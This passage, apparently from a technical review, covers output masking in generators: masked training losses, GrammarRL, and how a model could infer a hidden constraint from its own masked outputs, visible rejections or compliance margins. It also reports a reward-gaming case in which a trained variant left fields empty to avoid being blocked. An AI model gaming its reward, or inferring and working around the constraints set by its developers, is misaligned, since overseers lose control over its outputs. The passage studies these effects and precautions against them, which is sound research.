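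If a model without a mask favours the wrong group, the right group has at most half the probability, and the support loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A model with an average excess loss of ε therefore favours the wrong group in at most a fraction ε / ln 2 of cases, and it needs enough layers to reach that accuracy. The masked loss imposes no such requirement, because the mask evaluates the formula.

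The results below are averages over two training runs, except in the last column. That column gives the formula size up to which the ordinary model picked the right group at least 95% of the time.

| Layers | Excess with the masked loss | Excess with the ordinary loss | Operators handled by the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00003 | 1.10 | 3 to 4 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.84 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.00003 | 0.53 | 7 to 8 |

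Over 99.6% of the ordinary models' excess was support loss. The extra layers made these models better at arithmetic, which means the models were learning the rule.

Kim also looked at the probabilities before masking for the models trained on the masked loss. These models gave the legal group the most probability about one time in five, the rate expected from guessing. Their outputs under the mask were nearly perfect, but their behaviour suggests they had learned nothing about which group was legal. This is the best evidence so far that a generator can learn a task from legal examples without learning the rule that governs them.

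Kim, however, designed the task so that not knowing the formula's value would do no harm. The preferences were the same in every group, so the value was useful only for the rule. A building generator, by contrast, needs facts such as the restaurant's capacity for the design as well as for the rule.

According to the last theorem, a model trained on the masked loss needs no more data than an ordinary one to reach the same accuracy under the mask. The proof assumes that the network's scores change in proportion to its weights, and that learning to suppress forbidden tokens has no systematic effect on predictions in new situations. Kim acknowledges that the experiments don't establish either assumption for real training. The experimental results do agree with the conclusion, since models trained on the masked loss with 2.4 million examples had a lower error under the mask (0.0004) than ordinary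 models trained with 36 million (0.007).

All these networks were tiny, with a vocabulary of 134 tokens and at most eight layers. Kim counted the loss only at the positions where the model had to answer. No one knows whether the savings carry over to large models and real languages.

### Permission to ignore a rule

A model can reach the lowest masked loss whether or not it has learned the rule. Suppose x follows a prefix in four training examples and y in one, and z is forbidden. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for x, y and z give the lowest possible masked loss. So do 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, because removing z and rescaling the rest gives 0.8 and 0.2 again. Training on the masked loss therefore doesn't push a model that already avoids z to start producing it.

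Some effects of the rule also reach the weights through the allowed choices. A generator trained on legal restaurant layouts learns to prefer those with room for a second exit, because they are common among its examples. It can learn this without lowering the score of a forbidden step, and it could use such patterns to infer the rule itself.

Relaxing the rule later causes another problem. If a new regulation allows z, the model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 will never output it, while the model with 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 will output it half the time, although no training example contained it. The masked loss never trained the score for z, so its value is arbitrary. Making a rule stricter is safer, because the mask then only removes options whose scores the model has learned.

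A developer can also treat rules differently. Kim shows that the support loss splits further when masks apply one after another. Suppose that a generator puts 80% of its probability on steps that keep the design file readable, and 40% on steps that also obey the fire code. The support loss is then

−ln 0.4 = −ln 0.8 − ln (0.4 / 0.8), or 0.916 = 0.223 + 0.693.

The developer could keep the 0.223, so that the generator learns the file format, and drop the 0.693, so that training doesn't teach it the fire code. Kim mentions weighting the parts separately but tests only dropping all of them.

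Two applied systems have used a masked loss to adapt existing language models. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates instructions for robots into temporal logic, a notation that can express ideas such as "eventually" and "always". At each training step, the grammar left between 1 and 20 valid tokens out of about 32,000. The system improved accuracy over earlier systems by an average of 5.49%, and by 14.06% on instructions from unfamiliar domains. But it also used a new method for identifying the objects and actions in an instruction, so the masked loss accounts for only part of the improvement.

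English and colleagues also prove that the masked loss is never larger than the ordinary one. This follows from Kim's formula, because the support loss can't be negative. The inequality doesn't by itself show that the model is better.

Liao and colleagues isolated the effect of the masked loss by adding it to a recommender that already masked its output. The right product then appeared among the ten recommendations in 14.4% of cases for films, up from 14.0%, and in 6.1% for toys, up from 5.8%. For video games, the figure stayed at 7.5%. The mask was on in all these tests, so they don't show whether the models trained with the masked loss learned less about the catalogue.

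### Sampling with the mask and scoring without it

*GrammarRL* deliberately uses the mask in one half of training and not in the other. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, wanted to improve a model's masked outputs without any correct answers to learn from. For each input, the method works as follows:

1. The model produces four outputs under the mask, three at random and one by beam search, which looks for a likely output by extending several candidates at once.
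2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the mask. The score combines the probability of the output given the input with the probability of reconstructing the input from the output.
3. Training raises the unmasked probability of outputs that score better than the other three and lowers that of outputs that score worse, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

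The scores use unmasked probabilities, so heavily blocked outputs tend to score badly, and the model learns to avoid the choices that lead to them. GrammarRL stores this information in extra weights inside the model, whereas the corrections described earlier keep it in tables or temporary weights outside the generator.

One example comes from translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs. The untrained model gave "THE" a probability of 82% as the start of a translation and began with it. No gloss existed for the article, so the grammar forced the model to continue to "THEREFORE-DESC", which it had given almost no probability there. After training, the model no longer made this mistake.

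Tuccio and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama model on gloss translation, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in sentences. Scores under the mask rose in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 9.8 points. The largest gain was in gloss translation with the 1-billion-parameter model, from 34.2 to 57.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In finding names, beam search with the untrained model still did better at all three sizes. They trained each model only once, so they didn't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

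It is unclear how much of the grammar the models learned, because Tuccio and colleagues always tested with the mask on and don't report how often outputs would be valid without it. The training raises the probability of legal tokens after a good output and lowers it after a bad one. When all four outputs need about the same amount of blocking, these changes largely cancel. The prompts also listed the permitted categories or some of the permitted words, so the models didn't have to learn the whole rule from training.

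A variant that used only the probability of the output given the input learned to avoid being blocked by leaving fields empty, which is always legal in the names task. It left 23.7% of the fields that should have contained a name empty, up from 8.6% before training. A building generator with a similar reward might learn to leave out the parts of a building that have the most rules.

Tuccio and colleagues note that a change to the grammar would require training the model again.

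### Which kinds of training carry the rule

The table lists the training methods from this section and the experiments on games and code. "Pressure" means that training lowers the scores of forbidden steps.

| Training set-up | Pressure against forbidden steps | Rule knowledge in the weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, mask during generation only | None | Unchanged | The weights stay the same |
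| Imitation of legal or masked outputs, ordinary loss | Yes, from the support loss | Yes | Liao and colleagues, Roy and colleagues |
| Imitation of the same outputs, masked loss | None | At chance in one artificial test; earlier knowledge can remain | Kim |
| Rewards, with masked choices and masked updates | None | Little | Huang and Ontañón, Hou and colleagues |
| Rewards, with masked choices and unmasked updates | Yes, after good outcomes | Yes in games; not measured for GrammarRL | Hou and colleagues, Tuccio and colleagues |
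| Masked training with an extra task of predicting the mask | The mask supplies the answers | Yes, with 99% accurate predictions | Zabounidis and colleagues |
| Rewards for passing the mask's checker | Yes | Yes, with unmasked validity up from 72% to 92% | Biagiola and colleagues |
| Penalties for illegal steps | Yes | Yes, and the avoidance can spread to legal steps | Sayegh and colleagues, Zabounidis and colleagues |

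## Inferring a hidden rule from permitted outputs and blocked steps

Even without further training, a generator can pick up information about a rule from the designs it reads, including the one it is working on. Suppose that a hidden rule requires doors to be at least 850 mm wide, and that the doors in a set of masked plans are equally likely to have any width from 850 to 1,200 mm. The widths of *n* doors divide this range of 350 mm into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The narrowest door therefore exceeds the hidden minimum by an average of

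350 / (*n* + 1) mm.

With 34 doors, the average is 10 mm, and a single office building can have more doors. Legal limits also tend to be round numbers, so a narrowest door of 857 mm would already suggest the right answer.

The estimate is this accurate only if some designs come close to the limit. If the generator nearly always produces doors 1,000 mm wide, hundreds of plans may contain no narrower door, and the minimum permitted width could be anything below 1,000 mm.

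The rules that are easiest to mask are often also the easiest to infer. If a code approves ten insulation materials and the generator uses them equally often, all ten will have appeared after an average of 29 choices. A rule that depends on the building's use, height and sprinklers takes longer to infer, because the examples have to cover the different combinations. But a rule can be easy to infer and still hard to mask. In the earlier example of rooms on two 15-metre floors, the rule is just a maximum length, which anyone could guess from a few finished plans, but an exact mask has to solve an NP-hard problem to avoid dead ends.

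### What legal examples leave open

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Gold studied what a learner can conclude from legal examples alone. The learner receives an endless sequence in which every legal string eventually appears, and it guesses the rule after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct rule. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every rule in a family that includes a rule for each finite set of strings and at least one rule that permits infinitely many strings.

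The proof supposes that a rule permits either some finite list of product codes or every possible code. An opponent shows the learner one code repeatedly until the learner guesses that only this code is permitted, then adds a second code and repeats both until the learner guesses the list of two, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current list at some stage, it fails in the case where that list is the rule. If it always guesses the current list, it changes its guess forever and fails in the case where every code is permitted.

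This theorem does little to prevent a learner from inferring a hidden building rule. A learner that assumes the rule is a single minimum width has far fewer possibilities to consider, and the width of the narrowest door it has seen will eventually match that minimum. It can also use how often different widths appear in the masked outputs, which Gold's learner can't rely on. If 30% of the generator's doors would be narrower than 850 mm without a mask, there is only about a 3% chance that ten unmasked doors in a row would all be at least that wide.

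Illegal examples make learning easier. Gold showed that a learner given labelled examples of both legal and illegal strings can identify any rule that a context-free grammar can express. How much a generator can infer therefore depends on whether it receives feedback on its failures.

### Silent masks, visible rejections and filters

A learner does even better if it can choose what to ask. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Angluin gave an algorithm that recovers any finite-state rule by asking whether particular strings are legal. Suppose the rule is that a pipe must pass a pressure test before anyone insulates it. The learner asks about "insulate", which is illegal, and then about "test, insulate", which is legal. Since insulating is legal only after the test, the rule must have separate states for before and after it.

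Angluin's learner must also be able to propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample if the rule is wrong. The number of questions then grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Without counterexamples, finding a rule that forbids one sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices could take about a million questions.

The table applies these ideas to the door rule. It assumes that the generator already knows the minimum is between 700 and 1,200 mm.

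| Arrangement | What reaches the generator during a run | Doors needed to find the minimum to about 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter without feedback | Nothing about the rule | No number is enough |
| Silent mask | Its own earlier steps, all of them legal | About 34 |
| Visible rejection | Each blocked step and the fact that it was blocked | 6, if it tries the right widths |

With a filter, the text that the generator reads comes from its own unrestricted choices and contains no trace of the rule.

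The only evidence a silent mask leaves is the steps that appear in the text. A standard language model computes its next step from the text so far, so it can't directly detect that an outside program removed an option. But the text may contain a step to which the model gave a very low probability. In the PyTorch example, the model gave "rank" a high probability after "matrix", but with the mask it usually wrote "power" instead.

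If the generator can see when a step is rejected, each attempt serves as one of Angluin's questions. The generator can try 950 mm and then keep halving the remaining range, which narrows a 500 mm range to less than 8 mm in six attempts. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess, gives the agent even more information by including the currently allowed moves in the agent's description of the situation. Choosing any other move brings a penalty and ends the episode.

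A generator that sees rejections may not use them well. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias, the tendency to test only examples that fit one's current guess. In its test, a language model has to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and receiving "yes" or "no". A generator trying to design good buildings has a similar limitation, because it proposes doors it expects to be useful. If it always tries 900 mm, it will never find out whether 860 mm is legal.

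### Recovering constraints from behaviour

Robotics researchers have developed methods for inferring a rule from the behaviour of someone who obeys it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model of how an agent would behave if nothing were forbidden, then look for the constraint that best explains why the observed behaviour differs.

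If a proposed constraint would rule out a fraction *q* of the agent's unconstrained routes, weighted by their probability, then each remaining route becomes more likely by a factor of 1 / (1 − *q*). The probability of *N* observed routes that all obey the constraint rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *q*)^*N*.

The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any observed route. Taken literally, this would forbid everything nobody has been seen to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, such as a single place or type of movement, and stopping when the improvement is small. They measure the improvement as −ln(1 − *q*), which is also the support loss from the previous section. Their threshold is 0.1, so a constraint must rule out at least 9.5% of the routes still open.

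In the first experiment, simulated agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from one bottom corner to the other. From 100 routes, the method found constraints on places, a type of movement and a marked area. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agents would almost never have moved that way anyway. With fewer routes, more of the constraints it proposed were false.

The second experiment used the recorded paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry compared these with paths people had taken across the same space without the obstacle. From the difference, the method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the approach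 to actions with uncertain results.

Scobee and Sastry's method requires examples with no violations, which a correct mask produces. It also requires a model of unconstrained behaviour, which a generator reading its own masked design already has in its own probabilities. At the restaurant's exit, the generator put 0.40 of its probability on legal doors. If a building has five such exits and all of them open outward only, those five choices are about 98 times as likely under the correct rule as under no rule.

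A stricter rule that allowed no other type of door would make it 412 times as likely, so the generator could easily infer the wrong rule. Only a door that swings both ways and has a view panel would correct that mistake.

Inferring a rule from somebody else's designs is harder. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so constraint-inference methods generally assume the goal is known. If every exit in a collection of plans opens outward, the architects may have been obeying a rule or may have preferred such doors, and a new generator trained on the collection has no information to distinguish the two.

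Scobee and Sastry's method compares a limited list of places and actions one by one. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that predicts whether any action is allowed. They tested it on two simulated robots that move more easily backwards than forwards. A hidden rule barred the robots from the area behind a line. The method learned only from examples of robots that obeyed the rule, and the new robots it trained performed as well as those in the examples.

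Anwar and colleagues then tested whether the inferred constraint was the right one by applying it to a robot with two disabled legs and another with a different task. Both performed as well as robots given the true constraint. Two simpler methods failed this test because the constraints they inferred were too broad. Robots trained with them never broke the rule but earned less reward than robots that ignored it. One of these methods had matched Anwar and colleagues' method on the original robots. A generator can therefore obey a rule perfectly after seeing legal examples and still have inferred a much stricter one.

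### Language models that state a rule no example contains

These methods are programs built to look for constraints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model does something similar during ordinary training. They trained models on examples that imply a fact without stating it, then asked about the fact with no examples in the prompt. They wanted to know whether a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge that had been removed from its training data, which is close to the concern here.

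In one task, GPT-3.5 models learned to predict distances between familiar cities and five unknown places with names such as "City 50337". The familiar cities were all at least 2,000 km from the unknown place, and the distances contained some noise. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to pick a typical food from that place, giving the right one an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

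Another task is closer to the hidden door width, because the models can infer the hidden number only from frequencies. Each model learned to predict flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked about the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than the others did. Treutlein and colleagues could identify the coin from these probabilities for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

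The models could also write definitions of most of the simple functions they had learned from pairs of inputs and outputs, including x + 883, but they had trouble with more complex functions. When the examples came from a mixture of two functions and had no name attached, the models beat the baseline but still did poorly. Inferring a building rule would usually be more like this last case, because plans don't label the width of a door as the effect of clause 12.

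Later work found that models can also describe their own trained habits. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, and the models could then report that they were risk-seeking. A generator trained on masked outputs might similarly be able to report that its exit doors always open outward.

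A model can infer much more from a small clue if it has relevant prior knowledge. Once it identifies Paris from distances, it can infer that the local food is French without further evidence. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another of Betley and colleagues' results, in which training a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave in general as if it lived in that century. A general language model might likewise recognise Hong Kong's fire code from a few typical doors and corridors and recall other provisions from its original training. No study has tested this, and a generator that had never read any building code would have no provisions to recall.

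Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task this way and essentially failed on the cities and coins. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 hardly helped. However, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests.

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step were often worse at inferring hidden rules from a few examples than models that answered directly. They attribute this to errors that accumulate over the steps.

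*Witness* (2026) tests models far more capable than GPT-3.5 on interactive puzzle games with unstated rules. On eight games, Opus 5 scored 97.8 when the prompt stated the rules and 63.7 when a prompt of the same length gave only general advice, which suggests that it worked out many of the rules by playing. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 10.1 with the rules and 9.1 without them, so a model can also be given the rules and be unable to use them. But a player in these games, unlike a generator under a silent mask, sees what happens when a move fails.

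No published study appears to have tested whether a model infers a rule from the text it has already generated under a mask. Experiments that put examples in the prompt come closest, but researchers rather than the model wrote those examples.

Such a test could apply the mask while the model generates the first half of a building, then switch it off and count the violations in the second half. Fewer violations than usual would not prove that the model had inferred the rule, because language models tend to continue patterns. After six doors that open outward, a seventh is likely even if the model has not inferred the rule. Asking the model for the minimum width, or for a type of door that hadn't appeared yet, would be more informative.

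### Learning a mask from failed attempts

Some researchers want an agent to learn the mask because computing it takes too many resources. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of civil engineering, where checking one change to a design may take extensive simulation. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between situations by choosing actions.) In their setting, no outside program blocks invalid actions, but choosing one ends the episode.

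They assume that an action is valid if a weighted sum of its features is positive. The agent knows the features but not the weights, and every attempt reveals the exact sum. As an invented example, let a door be legal if

width in mm − 5 × number of people − 600

is positive, so that the limit for 50 people is 850 mm. The agent tries three doors.

| Width (mm) | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 50 |
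| 900 | 40 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 150 |

An extra 100 mm adds 100 points, so each millimetre adds 1 point. Ten fewer people add 50 points, so each person subtracts 5. The constant must then be −600. The agent has recovered the whole rule from three attempts, all of them legal doors.

Each attempt gives one equation, so *d* attempts with independent features are enough to find *d* unknown weights. Reboul and colleagues prove that an agent makes at most *d* mistakes if it never takes an action it could have known to be invalid. They also construct cases in which any agent's losses must grow roughly in proportion to *d*.

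This speed depends on the exact score. If the mask revealed only whether a door is legal, the generator would have to search for the limit, as in the six attempts in the earlier table. A silent mask would reveal even less. But compliance software often reports a margin, for example that a corridor is 200 mm wider than necessary. If the generator receives these reports, it can work out the limit from designs that pass.

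Reboul and colleagues also show that an agent can choose experiments that put little reward at risk. One of their algorithms goes straight for the uncertain action with the highest possible reward, even though a failure may lose the whole episode. The other can first collect rewards from actions it knows to be valid and test an uncertain one near the end, when a failure loses little.

They then changed the mask and let the agent keep what it had learned about the old one. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, this reduced the losses when the new mask was close to the old one. The planning algorithm's advantage accumulated over a series of five related masks.

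### Limiting what the generator can infer

The easiest precaution is to hide rejections and margins from the generator, although this makes repair harder. Developers could also hide the legal steps by using a filter instead of a mask. In the earlier example of a 500-step design, the generator would then need about 152 attempts to produce each legal design.

Clearing the generator's memory between runs limits it to the evidence in one design. It could infer the minimum door width only to within about 58 mm on average from a café with five doors, but still to within 10 mm from an office building with 34. The generator also loses anything else it could have learned from earlier projects, such as a client's preferences. And the client can reintroduce the rule by accident, for instance by mentioning in the next brief that an inspector measured the doors.

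Developers can also avoid retraining the generator on its outputs, but they give up improvements such as the average gain of 9.8 points that Tuccio and colleagues obtained. They would also have to keep published designs out of later training sets. Real buildings present the same problem because most obey the local code. A generator trained on plans from one city has been trained on thousands of legal doors before any mask is applied. Training on plans from many countries would obscure the local limits, but it would also teach the generator whatever their codes have in common.

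The program could also vary the mask, for example by drawing a new minimum width between 850 and 950 mm for each building. Every door would still be legal, but if each building contributes one door, only about one door in 700 would fall within 10 mm of the true limit, compared with one in 35 under a fixed mask. The generator would need about 20 times as many examples to get one that close.

However, the mask also forbids an average of one-seventh of the legal range. For doors, this may waste a little floor space. For a rule such as the restaurant's 300 m² limit, randomly lowering the limit by up to 100 m² would often make the design impossible, because the compulsory rooms already need 260 m².
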